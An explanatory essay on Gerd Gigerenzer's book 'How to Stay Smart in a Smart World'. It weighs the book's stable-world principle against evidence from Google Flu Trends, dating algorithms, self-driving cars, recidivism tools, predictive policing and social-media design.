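# Gerd Gigerenzer's How to Stay Smart in a Smart World (2022)

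## What does the book argue, and what is the stable-world principle?

*How to Stay Smart in a Smart World: Why Human Intelligence Still Beats Algorithms* (2022) is a popular book by the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer about which decisions people can safely hand to artificial intelligence (AI) and which they should keep. Gigerenzer is director emeritus at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin and directs the Harding Center for Risk Literacy at the University of Potsdam. He studies heuristics, which are simple decision rules that use only a little of the available information. He has long argued that they work well in the right setting, while many other psychologists have studied them mainly as a source of mistakes.

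Allen Lane published the British edition in 2022, and MIT Press published the American one in August of that year. Although Bertelsmann had already published a German version, *Klick*, in 2021, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development lists it as a translation in its publication list *Gerd Gigerenzer*. The book was out in both languages before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

*How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* has eleven chapters in two parts. Part I, "The Human Affair with AI", opens with online dating and then sets out the stable-world principle. Its other chapters cover how machines have shaped ideas of intelligence, self-driving cars, common sense, and a flu forecast that could be less accurate than a prediction from a single data point. Part II, "High Stakes", covers secret or incomprehensible algorithms, surveillance, the psychology of getting users hooked, safety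 and self-control, and telling fact from fake.

Gigerenzer writes against two camps, which Evan Nesterak describes in *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, a 2022 interview with Gigerenzer for Behavioral Scientist. The "tech-savior" camp expects algorithms to surpass people and welcomes it. The doomsday camp expects a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, to wipe people out. Both assume that algorithms know better than humans, which Gigerenzer denies. In a passage reprinted as *From the Page* (2025), he complains that enthusiasts tell people to wait for AI to get smarter and never suggest that people might need to become smarter too. An endnote quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman: "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible."

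The subtitle overstates the book's argument, which doesn't need so strong a claim. Gigerenzer accepts that machines outperform people at many tasks and tries to identify where that advantage ends.

### The principle and the reasoning behind it

The stable-world principle separates the tasks that suit complex algorithms from those that don't. In the chapter that Behavioral Scientist excerpted as *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, Gigerenzer writes that these algorithms do best in "well-defined, stable situations" with a great deal of data, while the human mind evolved to deal with uncertainty, whether data are plentiful or scarce. He was blunter in his interview with Behavioral Scientist, saying that algorithms will be much better than people at chess, Go or a routine industrial process, but that "they are not good" where human behaviour is involved or someone has to predict the future.

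The argument starts from the distinction between risk and uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight made famous in 1921. Under risk, a person knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities, as at a roulette table. Under uncertainty, nobody can know all the outcomes or probabilities in advance. Someone starting a new kind of business can't look up the odds, and the business may fail for a reason nobody foresaw. More observations make an estimate more accurate when the odds are fixed, but old observations may no longer apply when the process that produced them can change.

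Fitting the past is also different from predicting the future. A formula with enough adjustable numbers (parameters) can fit every past data point, including chance variations, but its predictions of new data then get worse. Statisticians call this overfitting. Forbes (2024), in a review titled *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, compares it to a gunslinger who shoots first and draws the target afterwards.

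Why a rule that throws information away can come out ahead is a matter of arithmetic. For a numerical prediction, the average squared error breaks down like this:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022), which Gigerenzer co-authored, explains bias and variance by imagining the same model trained repeatedly on fresh samples from one population. Bias is the gap between the model's average prediction and the true average. Variance is how much its predictions differ from one training sample to the next. Extra parameters tend to lower bias and raise variance. A rule with no parameters has nothing to estimate, so training adds no variance, and the rule predicts more accurately than a complex model whenever its extra squared bias is smaller than the variance it avoids. More data reduce the complex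 model's variance, which is why the stable-world principle includes large amounts of data as well as stability.

One of Gigerenzer's favourite examples is investment. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for a method of dividing money among assets. The method requires estimates of each asset's future average return and variance, and of how each pair of assets moves together, which comes to 1,325 estimates for 50 assets. In an interview on the website of the AI company Fractal, Gigerenzer said that Markowitz invested his own retirement savings by the "1/N" rule, which puts an equal share of the money in each asset and requires no estimates.

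The argument so far would hold in a perfectly stable world with too little data. Change adds a separate reason, and the clearest account of it comes from a critic, the Oxford economist Jennifer Castle. In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2021), she considers a quantity whose average suddenly shifts without the forecaster noticing. Suppose it jumps from 2% to 5%. A model fitted to the old average will keep missing by about three points until somebody refits it. A rule that repeats the latest observation misses by three points only once, because the next forecast starts from the new level. However, the rule also carries last period's random error into its forecast, which doubles the variance of the forecast error.

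Collecting more data of the same kind helps with estimation error but not with a shift that the data do not yet reflect.

IBM's question-answering computer Watson beat the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. According to the Publishers Weekly review, Gigerenzer finds the win less impressive than it looked because the match excluded certain kinds of questions. Forbes reports that the book also treats Watson's use in cancer detection as a case of oversold AI. The contrast fits the principle well enough, since a quiz clue has an agreed answer and the organisers can adjust the rules to suit the machine, while a cancer patient's record is incomplete and doctors keep revising the treatments. But a medical product can also disappoint because of poor training data or careless marketing, and neither review gives enough detail to distinguish these causes. The book's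 flu example is a better test of the principle because anyone can check the numbers.

### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate, from people's searches, what share of visits to American doctors was for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects the actual figure from clinics but publishes it late, while Google could estimate it within about a day. In the Behavioral Scientist excerpt, Gigerenzer says the engineers went through some 50 million search terms, tested 450 million candidate models and settled on a secret formula with 45 terms. They trained it on data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on data from 2007 to 2008, when its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

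When swine flu arrived out of season in spring 2009, the algorithm underestimated it. Gigerenzer attributes this to the algorithm having learned from earlier years to expect flu in winter. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), a team from Google and the CDC, measured the error in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*. During the first wave, from late March to early August, the correlation fell to 0.29, and over the whole pandemic period to December the model's estimates were on average 1.4 percentage points too low. The team also suggests a more specific cause. Terms for complications of flu, such as pneumonia and bronchitis, had made up 48% of the model's search volume, and people searched for them less than the level of illness would have implied.

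Google introduced a revised model that September with about 160 search terms. Gigerenzer sees this as fighting complexity with complexity, but Cook and colleagues describe a planned annual update that used the same basic method and shifted weight from searches about complications to searches about flu symptoms. The new model correlated at 0.95 with the first wave, but Google had used that wave to build it, so the correlation shows fit and is little evidence of predictive accuracy. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than 50%. Google's engineers asked whether their model was too simple and revised it in 2013 and again in 2014, and the company closed the service in 2015. Gigerenzer blames changes in the virus and in people's behaviour, since many searched for flu out of curiosity. Curiosity could explain the estimates that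 were too high, but hardly those of 2009, which were too low.

Complexity may not explain the failure, because Google searched through an enormous number of terms but produced a simple formula. It combined the chosen terms into a single number, the share of searches related to flu, and fitted a linear model to it. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, list three flaws. Google did not use new CDC reports to correct the model during a season, the single number hid changes in how people used individual terms, and the model ignored the flu's recent course and seasonal pattern. The last flaw is hard to reconcile with Gigerenzer's account of 2009, because a model with no seasonal component could have "learned" about winter only indirectly, through search terms that happened to be popular in winter.

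### One data point, and what a better model did

Gigerenzer's alternative is the recency heuristic, which predicts that the share of doctor visits that are flu-related this week will equal the CDC's figure for last week. Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared it with Google Flu Trends' published estimates for every week from 18 March 2007 to 9 August 2015. The heuristic was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. Predicting zero every week would have given an average error of about 1.8 points. The results are almost the same without the period before Google's first update, and the heuristic was closer in most weeks in each of the country's ten surveillance regions.

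Critics had pointed out that the CDC revises its reports for weeks after publication, so a forecaster at the time would have had a less accurate number to copy. The authors reran the test with the first published reports where these were available. The gap narrowed to 0.27 against 0.42, but the heuristic was still more accurate.

Two results in the same paper qualify the lesson that less is more. An ordinary regression on last week's figure, with two parameters refitted every week, did as well as the heuristic on the final data and slightly better on the first reports, with an error of 0.24. A rule as simple as the heuristic, which copied the figure from the same time a year earlier, was off by 0.73, far worse than Google. The recency heuristic seems to work well because of which data point it uses.

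Yang and colleagues' model, ARGO ("autoregression with Google search data"), combines search terms with past flu reports. Each week it is refitted to the previous two years of data, with a statistical penalty that forces it to drop most of its inputs. On average, it used 14 of the 100 candidate search terms. Their paper includes a "naive" benchmark identical to the recency heuristic, so ARGO can be compared directly with the heuristic. The table gives the benchmark's average error from 2009 to 2015 and the errors of the other two methods as multiples of it. A multiple below 1 means the method had a smaller error than the heuristic.

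| Period | Recency heuristic (percentage points) | Google Flu Trends (multiple) | ARGO (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 0.201 | 1.83 | 0.65 |
| Swine flu, 2009 | 0.425 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 2010–11 season | 0.259 | 1.26 | 0.57 |
| 2011–12 season | 0.135 | 3.28 | 0.75 |
| 2012–13 season | 0.325 | 5.03 | 0.65 |
| 2013–14 season | 0.212 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 2014–15 season | 0.295 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

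ARGO beat the heuristic in every period, with about a third less error overall. Google's poor average comes mostly from two terrible seasons, and it did better than the heuristic in the last two seasons. Its good score for the swine flu may overstate its accuracy since, as Yang and colleagues note, those estimates may come from a model already fitted to the outbreak. A rule that repeats last week's figure is also late on every rise and fall. Week-to-week changes in the heuristic's predictions correlated at 0.44 with the real changes, against 0.71 for Google and 0.76 for ARGO. A health official who wants to know whether an epidemic is taking off may care more about tracking these changes than about average error.

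Google's searches, then, did contain information that the latest CDC report lacked. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, reach the same conclusion with a different method. They fed Google's old estimates and three weeks of flu reports into a standard machine-learning method, and the mean squared error of the estimates fell by 44%. They also object that critics judged the service as a replacement for official surveillance, when Google had designed it as a supplement. After Flu Trends closed, Ning, Yang and Kou (2019) continued the approach with a regional successor to ARGO. In *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data*, they report 30% less error from 2009 to 2018 than the best alternative they tested.

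Google Flu Trends still failed, and Gigerenzer's comparison still holds, but this evidence weakens the inference he draws from it. ARGO works partly because it uses methods he recommends, discarding data more than two years old and ignoring most of the information it could use. But it is still a complex algorithm that runs on a great deal of data, and it predicts flu, which he calls unstable, better than the simple rule does.

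### Purchases and presidents

Gigerenzer says the flu case is "neither a fluke nor an exception", and Katsikopoulos and colleagues support this with a range of results. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong reviewed 97 comparisons and found that complex forecasting methods had on average 27% more error than simple ones. Managers at an airline and a clothing firm assumed that customers who had bought nothing for nine months would not return. This rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing firm's, compared with 27% and 25% for a standard statistical model. The two methods were equally accurate for an online CD retailer.

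The most famous example is the historian Allan Lichtman's "Keys to the White House", a checklist of yes/no statements about the party in power, such as whether the sitting president is its candidate or whether nobody seriously contested its nomination. Lichtman derived the keys from elections between 1860 and 1980 and gives them all equal weight. If enough of them are false, the checklist predicts that the governing party will lose. Forbes presents it as an example of the transparent rules the book argues for, but counts eleven keys where Lichtman's list has thirteen. The main example of the checklist's success is the 2016 election, when Lichtman predicted that Donald Trump would win and most poll-based models favoured Hillary Clinton. Katsikopoulos and colleagues credit the keys with correctly predicting every election since 1984.

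That record was always a little generous to Lichtman, because in 2000 he picked Al Gore, who won the popular vote but lost the presidency. In 2024 he predicted that Kamala Harris would win, but Trump won. One clear miss in eleven elections is not bad for a checklist, but eleven elections are far too few to show that it beats more elaborate models, especially as several of them were easy to call. The checklist is also less mechanical than it looks. As Forbes observes, somebody has to decide what counts as a "serious" contest, and that person has usually seen the polls.

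### Can anyone judge stability in advance?

The stable-world principle can be tested and used only if people can judge whether a situation is stable before they try an algorithm on it. Otherwise, a defender of the principle can call the situation stable whenever a complex algorithm predicts well and unstable whenever it fails. The principle could then never be wrong, and it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to buy the software. Gigerenzer's practical advice depends on people judging stability beforehand. In the Fractal interview, he recommends that anyone offered an AI application first work out whether the situation is stable or uncertain, and avoid current AI if it is uncertain.

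The stable-world principle is easy to apply to extreme cases like chess, which has fixed rules, or a new war, which doesn't. Flu falls in between because it has a yearly rhythm but also occasional shocks. A reader who followed the book's advice would have avoided ARGO.

Castle thinks the principle should distinguish models by whether they adapt when the data shift, not by whether they are simple or complex. She points out that forecasters have no agreed definition of "simple" and "complex", and that some very simple models are useless. Complex models can be built to adapt, and a highly complex method won M4, a large forecasting competition. The recency heuristic fails when growth is exponential, because if cases double every week, its forecast is half the true number every week. In *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, Ben Taieb and Taylor add that Gigerenzer's team tested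 a single time series. They also question the inference that a model with many parameters will predict badly, since some very large models, including neural networks, fit their training data exactly and still predict new data well. They knew of no study of whether this happens in forecasting, so their point weakens the general argument but doesn't settle the flu case.

Gigerenzer and his co-authors responded in Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*. They say that simple and complex models each do better in some situations, and that the task is to identify those situations rather than to decide which kind is more accurate in general. They call this the study of ecological rationality. Some of this work has already been done, including Castle's own analysis of a sudden shift. Another result concerns situations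 where the most important clue outweighs all the lesser ones combined, so a rule that uses only the best clue loses little or nothing by ignoring the rest.

The reply also draws a distinction that a buyer could use as a rough test beforehand. Developers often check an algorithm on cases drawn at random from the same pool as its training data, which the authors call out-of-sample testing. Out-of-population testing uses data from a later period or a different place, where things can happen that the training data never contained. A buyer can ask which of the two the seller has done, and whether the algorithm will face the kind of people and conditions it was trained on. Past volatility is a further clue, though a long stable record cannot rule out a sudden change such as swine flu. The original flu paper cites the writer William Sherden's finding that economists' forecasts did better than simple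 rules for steady quantities such as government spending, but worse for volatile ones such as interest rates.

The authors offer no criterion for the wide middle ground. They list as open research questions when big data and complex algorithms improve forecasts, and whether a formal theory could explain the difference. In the meantime, they recommend testing complex models against simple heuristics. That is sound, and Castle agrees with it, but it means trying the algorithm first, which is much more permissive than telling people to keep away.

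## Was the book right about dating apps, self-driving cars and predictive policing?

A test of an algorithm should compare it with the alternative, which in daily life is usually a person. Critics say Gigerenzer neglects that comparison. A former leader of data science teams who blogs as Performative Bafflement complains that Gigerenzer treats algorithms as failures because they make mistakes, even though unaided people would make many more. The complaint is more convincing for driving and criminal justice than for dating.

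### Dating apps

Some dating sites promise to calculate who suits whom. In the reviewer William Forbes's summary of Gigerenzer's chapter, they score a pair on similarity (such as the same faith or education), on complementarity (differences that fit together), and on how much each trait matters to each person. One barrister may like the idea of dating another barrister but be just as happy with a politician, while a second would consider only barristers. The score therefore needs to weight traits on a scale from desirable to essential.

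The dating site OkCupid published a simple formula of this kind. Users answered questions, marked the answers they would accept from a partner and said how much each question mattered, which OkCupid converted into 0, 1, 10, 50 or 250 points. It then combined the share of points that each person earned from the other:

match = √(share B earns from A × share A earns from B)

Suppose Anna gives 50 points to wanting children and 1 point to taste in music, and Ben gives the answer she wants only on children. He earns 50 of her 51 points, or 98%. If she earns half of his points, their match is √(0.98 × 0.50), or 70%. Because users choose the answers they want from a partner, people can match by differing as well as by being similar.

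McQueen, in *Book Review*, reports two of the problems the chapter raises, which are that people may not answer honestly and that they often react differently when they meet face to face. Forbes adds that people date partly to find out what they like, so the formula treats some tastes as fixed when they are still forming. The site also has a commercial reason not to match people too well, since a couple who fall in love at the first suggestion stop paying. But a site also loses customers if it disappoints them. According to Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026), apps such as Hinge and Grindr are counting on AI matchmakers, premium subscriptions and real-life events to win people back. The events are close to what Gigerenzer recommends, since he thinks meeting at work or at a party works at least as well as an app.

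The best test of matching supports him. In 2017 Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, analysed two sets of speed dates among 350 students. The students first completed a half-hour questionnaire covering more than 100 traits and preferences, then met about 12 people for four minutes each and rated their desire for each one. The researchers split every rating into parts:

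A's desire for B = overall average + how much A likes people in general + how much people in general like B + A's particular liking for B

Matching companies sell predictions of the last part, which was also the largest source of variation, so there was plenty to predict. The team used random forests, a machine-learning method that averages thousands of decision trees and can find combinations of traits that nobody thought to look for. The method predicted 4–18% of the variation in how choosy people were and 7–27% of the variation in how desirable others found them, but it could not predict who would particularly want whom.

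This fits Gigerenzer's claim but doesn't show that instability is the cause. The questionnaires may have lacked the relevant information, because nobody can report in advance how a conversation with a stranger will go. A few hundred students are also a small sample for machine learning, and a dating company has records of whom its users message and meet.

Newer evidence is only slightly more encouraging. Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2025) tested whether people prefer partners who match their stated ideals in *A worldwide test of the predictive validity of ideal partner preference matching*. Ideals do have some predictive power, but PsyPost's *The reality of romantic preferences* notes that how much they predict depends heavily on how researchers measure a match. Most people want a partner who is intelligent and attractive, so someone with both qualities will "match" almost everyone's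 ideals without being especially suited to anyone.

In *Love First, Know Later*, Shang, Yan and Liu (2025) had language models play the two people on a date and then rated the simulated conversation. They tested the ratings against real speed-dating results using AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen pair who matched above a randomly chosen pair who didn't. A coin toss scores 0.5. The simulations scored 0.60, while logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 0.61 and similarity between the two people scored 0.54. The first two scores are modest, and even they may reflect popularity rather than compatibility, since popular people match more often. Performative Bafflement would bet on GPT-5 or Gemini to choose partners better than people do by swiping. A stronger model might do so, but these simulations give little reason to expect it.

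Two other results look better for the algorithms. Setionago (2026), in *One highly desirable trait can dominate how you choose a romantic partner*, describes a computational model that accurately predicted whom people chose as potential partners and how quickly they decided. Hedrih (2025), in *Researchers predict romantic attraction using brain signals and AI*, reports moderate to high accuracy in predicting attraction in a small Israeli study that simulated a dating app. Neither shows that a company could predict, before two strangers meet, whether they will want each other afterward. The first result may appeal to Gigerenzer, because a choice dominated by one trait resembles the simple heuristics he studies.

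People's own judgement becomes useful once they have met. *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating*, a 2022 paper, used three sets of speed-dating data and found that first impressions helped predict what happened afterwards. People judge less well from a profile alone. In *Who Did I Swipe On?* (2025), those who read a particular person's profile more accurately were less likely to choose that person. Apps can still be worth using because they introduce people who would never otherwise meet. The sociologist Michael Rosenfeld and colleagues found that about 39% of heterosexual American couples who met in 2017 had met online. This is good evidence that the introductions work, but it is little evidence about the matching scores.

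### Self-driving cars

Gigerenzer doubts that a self-driving car can respond properly to people without understanding them. His example, as McQueen retells it, is a small child at the edge of the road. A human driver who sees a parent with the child knows the child is less likely to run out, but the car cannot make this judgement and has no concept of a pedestrian.

The publisher's description of *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* links self-driving cars to the "Russian tank fallacy", in which a neural network learns a cue in the background instead of the object. In the usual story, army researchers trained a network to recognise photographs of tanks. It worked perfectly at first but failed on new photographs, because the researchers had taken all the original tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones. In another version, they trained the network to tell Russian tanks from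 American ones, but it learned to detect blurry photographs. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many retellings, found no record of the experiment and concluded that it is probably an urban legend.

Neural networks do make this error. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It could almost perfectly identify the hospital system an X-ray came from, and this helped it predict the diagnosis because pneumonia was far more common in some hospitals' data than in others'. In three of five comparisons, the network did worse on X-rays from outside hospitals. Driverless cars with laser sensors and radar have some protection from this problem, since those instruments measure the distance to an object even if the software doesn't recognize it.

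Detecting an object is only the first step. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Forbes, who wrongly places the crash in Texas, uses it to show how people may have to restrict their own behaviour to suit machines. American crash investigators found that the car detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The crash clearly illustrates Gigerenzer's worry about systems built for a more orderly world than the one they operate in. The human backup failed too, because the safety driver was looking at a phone.

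The first of Gigerenzer's two forecasts about where the technology will go, as quoted by Performative Bafflement, is that "there will be no self-driving cars (Level 5 automation)". A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere a human could, while a Level 4 car drives itself only within set areas or conditions. In Fractal's *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*, Gigerenzer points out that every year Elon Musk promises Level 5 for the following year. Performative Bafflement replies that when Gigerenzer was writing, customers had already been able to book a fully autonomous car for two or three years. But Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened such rides to the general public only in October 2020, and its service is Level 4. The forecast has held so far, but it rules out only Level 5, so it could remain true even if most city taxis drove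 themselves.

His second forecast has done much worse. He expected Level 4 to require redesigned cities and roads, "such as wired highways from which human drivers are banned". In the Fractal interview he said more cautiously that people may eventually lose the right to drive. In a later interview, El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans*, he still expected Level 4 along with changes to infrastructure. Yet in February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, on ordinary streets shared with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. It had begun taking passengers on ordinary freeways the previous November. In China, Baidu's driverless taxis had reached 250,000 rides a week by October 2025. A ban on human drivers also looks remote. In Car Curious' *These are the only driving jobs that will remain in 2030*, Jack Stilgoe, who studies technology policy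 at University College London, calls it unrealistic to expect all human drivers to be replaced by 2035.

Gigerenzer was closer to the truth in saying that these cars need a stable environment. Waymo creates much of that stability by mapping an area in detail before offering rides there. In confusing situations, its cars can also send requests for advice to remote staff, though the software still controls the driving. Unusual events still cause trouble. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many cars sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed and cars blocked the streets. That same month, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past school buses stopped for children.

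Self-driving cars nevertheless compare well with human drivers. The figures Performative Bafflement cites, 85% fewer injury crashes and 57% fewer police-reported crashes per mile, come from an early Waymo study of about 7 million miles. A later study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo covered 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The second estimate has a wide margin of error because such crashes are rare, and the researchers work for the company. Even the 127 million miles Waymo had driven by September 2025 are too few to compare deaths reliably, since Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death.

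Missy Cummings, an engineer and prominent critic of the industry, told The Deep View that the biggest misconception about self-driving cars is that they are "actually self-driving". She said she is asking only for cars "slightly better than your average human driver", not for perfection. According to Waymo's figures, its cars easily meet that standard for injuries, at least where they operate.

A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 closely resembles Gigerenzer's roadside example. A child ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school, and a Waymo car hit the child, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. A wary driver, though, might have slowed down earlier on seeing the school. But a car can make up for a poor understanding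 of children by watching in every direction and braking quickly, which the roadside example leaves out.

### Courts and predictive policing

For decisions about crime, Gigerenzer has a second rule, the transparency-meets-accuracy principle. It holds that when the future is uncertain, an algorithm that people can inspect often predicts as well as a black-box algorithm, whose workings are secret or too complex for the people it affects to follow. Forbes gives an example from lending. In a competition to predict which borrowers would default, a Duke University team built a simple visual tool that was at least as accurate as its rivals.

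The court tool the book criticizes most is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* explains that its core version takes the answers to 137 questions, including whether a defendant's parents have been in prison, and produces risk scores from 1 to 10. The owner of COMPAS keeps the formula secret.

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS against 400 people recruited online. Each person read short descriptions of 50 real defendants and predicted which of them would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Dressel and Farid also found that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS, which strongly supports the transparency principle.

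The result for human judgement is less robust. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the original experiment made the task unusually easy. Participants saw just five relevant facts and learned after every case whether they had been right, while a judge reads long files and may never hear what happened. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and got almost the same result under the original conditions, but algorithms beat people in three other sets of cases.

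The gap was widest when reoffending was rare and people received no feedback. In one set, only 11% of defendants were later arrested for a violent crime. COMPAS was right 89% of the time and people without feedback 60%, because they greatly overestimated the danger. A rule predicting that nobody would reoffend would also have been right 89% of the time, so a better test is whether a method ranks the riskiest people highest. In another set, where people saw 15 facts about each defendant, the half they ranked as riskiest contained 58% of those who returned to prison. The half chosen by LSI-R, another risk assessment tool, contained 74%, and the half chosen by the researchers' logistic regression contained 80%.

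These findings count against Gigerenzer's practical advice more than against his principle. He told Behavioral Scientist that people should keep away from algorithms that predict reoffending and "train the experts" instead. Lin and colleagues' participants were not judges, so the experiment doesn't show how much training helps, but Gigerenzer has since described evidence that experienced judges also predict less accurately than algorithms. The regression that did best was a fairly simple model, which is consistent with his principle.

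That evidence appears in Gigerenzer's *Psychological AI* (2023), which discusses a rule for predicting whether defendants will miss their court dates. A defendant gets three points if aged 18 to 20, two if aged 21 to 30 and one if aged 31 to 50, plus two points for one missed court date or three for several. Anyone who scores above 3.5 has to post bail. A 25-year-old with no missed dates scores 2 and goes free, but with one missed date would score 4 and have to post bail. In tests on 165,000 cases, this rule matched machine-learning models that used 64 facts about each defendant, and it outperformed professional judges. Such comparisons always involve some estimation, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have turned up.

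The researchers used a statistical procedure and a large set of court records to find the two facts and their weights. More generally, Performative Bafflement argues that people probably need computers to discover Gigerenzer's simple rules. The rule is therefore strong evidence for transparent algorithms, but it does little to support leaving decisions to unaided judgement.

Transparency also matters for fairness. *Algorithmic fairness* (2025) recounts the news organisation ProPublica's finding that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Publishing a formula lets defendants see what counted against them and challenge it, though it doesn't remove such a disparity. A 2023 presentation to the New Mexico Legislature contrasted COMPAS with a transparent alternative, the Public Safety Assessment, which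 uses nine factors and had spread to 40 jurisdictions.

Predictive policing uses data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them, and Gigerenzer says it "doesn't work very well". In 2023 the news outlet The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica, formerly PredPol, had made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Each prediction named a type of crime, a small area and a police shift. Fewer than 100 matched a crime that someone later reported, a success rate below 0.5%. A Plainfield police captain said that officers had rarely used the predictions, if at all, so the rate was probably not low because patrols had scared criminals away.

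The figure is discouraging for anyone who expected to catch burglars in the act, but it doesn't show whether the software was better than guessing. Most small areas see no crime during any given shift, so even a good forecast will usually be wrong. The useful comparison is with what police would otherwise have done. In a 2015 study of forecasts in Los Angeles and Kent, England, George Mohler and colleagues found that an algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as trained analysts using their usual maps. Some of the researchers had founded PredPol, so the result needs independent confirmation, but it counts against Gigerenzer's advice to rely on experts. His transparency principle again has better support. In *Psychological AI* he cites research in which simple forecasts based on recent events were as accurate as random forests at predicting crime, under conditions the researchers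 specified.

Governments have since taken different approaches to predictive policing. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, such as Geolitica's, or tools that support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime. In August 2025 the British government announced plans for an AI crime map that would forecast where offences are likely to happen, with the full system due by 2030.

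## What does the book say about surveillance and social media, and what does it advise?

The second part of Gigerenzer's book is more about who uses algorithms and why than about how well they predict. It begins with the business model of Google and Facebook, which charge users nothing and make their money from adverts chosen for each person. Meta, Facebook's parent company, gets 97% of its revenue from adverts, Gigerenzer told Behavioral Scientist. A company needs as much personal data as it can get to choose these adverts, and it needs people to stay longer so that it can show them more. Gigerenzer therefore blames the business model for both the surveillance and the tricks that keep people scrolling. He calls it the internet's "original sin", a phrase he borrows from the internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman.

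Gigerenzer compares social media to a coffeehouse that gives its coffee away. Everyone goes there and enjoys meeting their friends, and the other coffeehouses go bankrupt. But the tables have microphones, the walls have cameras, and salespeople keep interrupting with offers tailored to each customer. Gigerenzer wants people to pay for social media with money, as they would for coffee in a real coffeehouse.

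It is hard to dispute that personalised advertising leads to surveillance, since nobody can tailor an advert without knowing something about the person who will see it. Advertising is less closely tied to the effort to hold people's attention. Netflix earns most of its money from subscriptions and still starts the next episode automatically, because people who stop watching may cancel. Gigerenzer also says that YouTube recommends more and more extreme videos because they keep people watching. But when Annie Chen and colleagues tracked what 1,181 Americans watched in 2020, they found that extremist channels drew mostly people who already held hostile views, many of whom subscribed or followed links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended such channels to anyone else. However, YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019, so the study can't rule out that the earlier system worked as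 Gigerenzer describes.

### Likes as rewards

Gigerenzer thinks the most important mechanism for users to understand is intermittent reinforcement, which means rewarding a behaviour only some of the time. The psychologist B. F. Skinner studied it in rats and pigeons. An animal that got food every time it pressed a lever soon stops pressing when the food stops, while one that got food unpredictably keeps pressing much longer. Gigerenzer sees the "like" button as a source of such unpredictable rewards, and in Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2023) he explains that people keep checking for likes because they never know when one will come.

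Gigerenzer prefers Skinner to George Orwell's *1984* as a guide to the digital world because Orwell's state has to coerce people, at least at first, while customers of the free coffeehouse like being there. Skinner held that outside rewards control behaviour and that freedom is an illusion, and he hoped to use conditioning to end war and famine. Gigerenzer suspects Skinner would have admired the technique but been disappointed to see it used to sell adverts.

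Björn Lindström and colleagues tested the reward part of this account in 2021 on more than a million posts by over 4,000 people, on Instagram and several smaller sites. Their model comes from research on how fast animals work for food. Posting again quickly takes effort, while waiting means going without likes. In a standard version of the theory, the cost of waiting a time τ between posts is

cost = C/τ + R × τ

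where C measures the effort and R is the average rate of likes. The cost is lowest when τ = √(C/R), so someone whose likes come four times as fast should wait half as long. People's posting followed the general pattern, with shorter gaps when likes had been more plentiful. In an experiment with 176 people on a simulated platform, the researchers changed the rate of likes themselves and got the same effect, which shows that likes were a cause.

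This is good evidence that likes work as rewards, but it doesn't test Gigerenzer's more specific claim that their unpredictability keeps people hooked, because the model uses the average rate of likes. The model also concerns posting, whereas most of the worry is about checking and scrolling.

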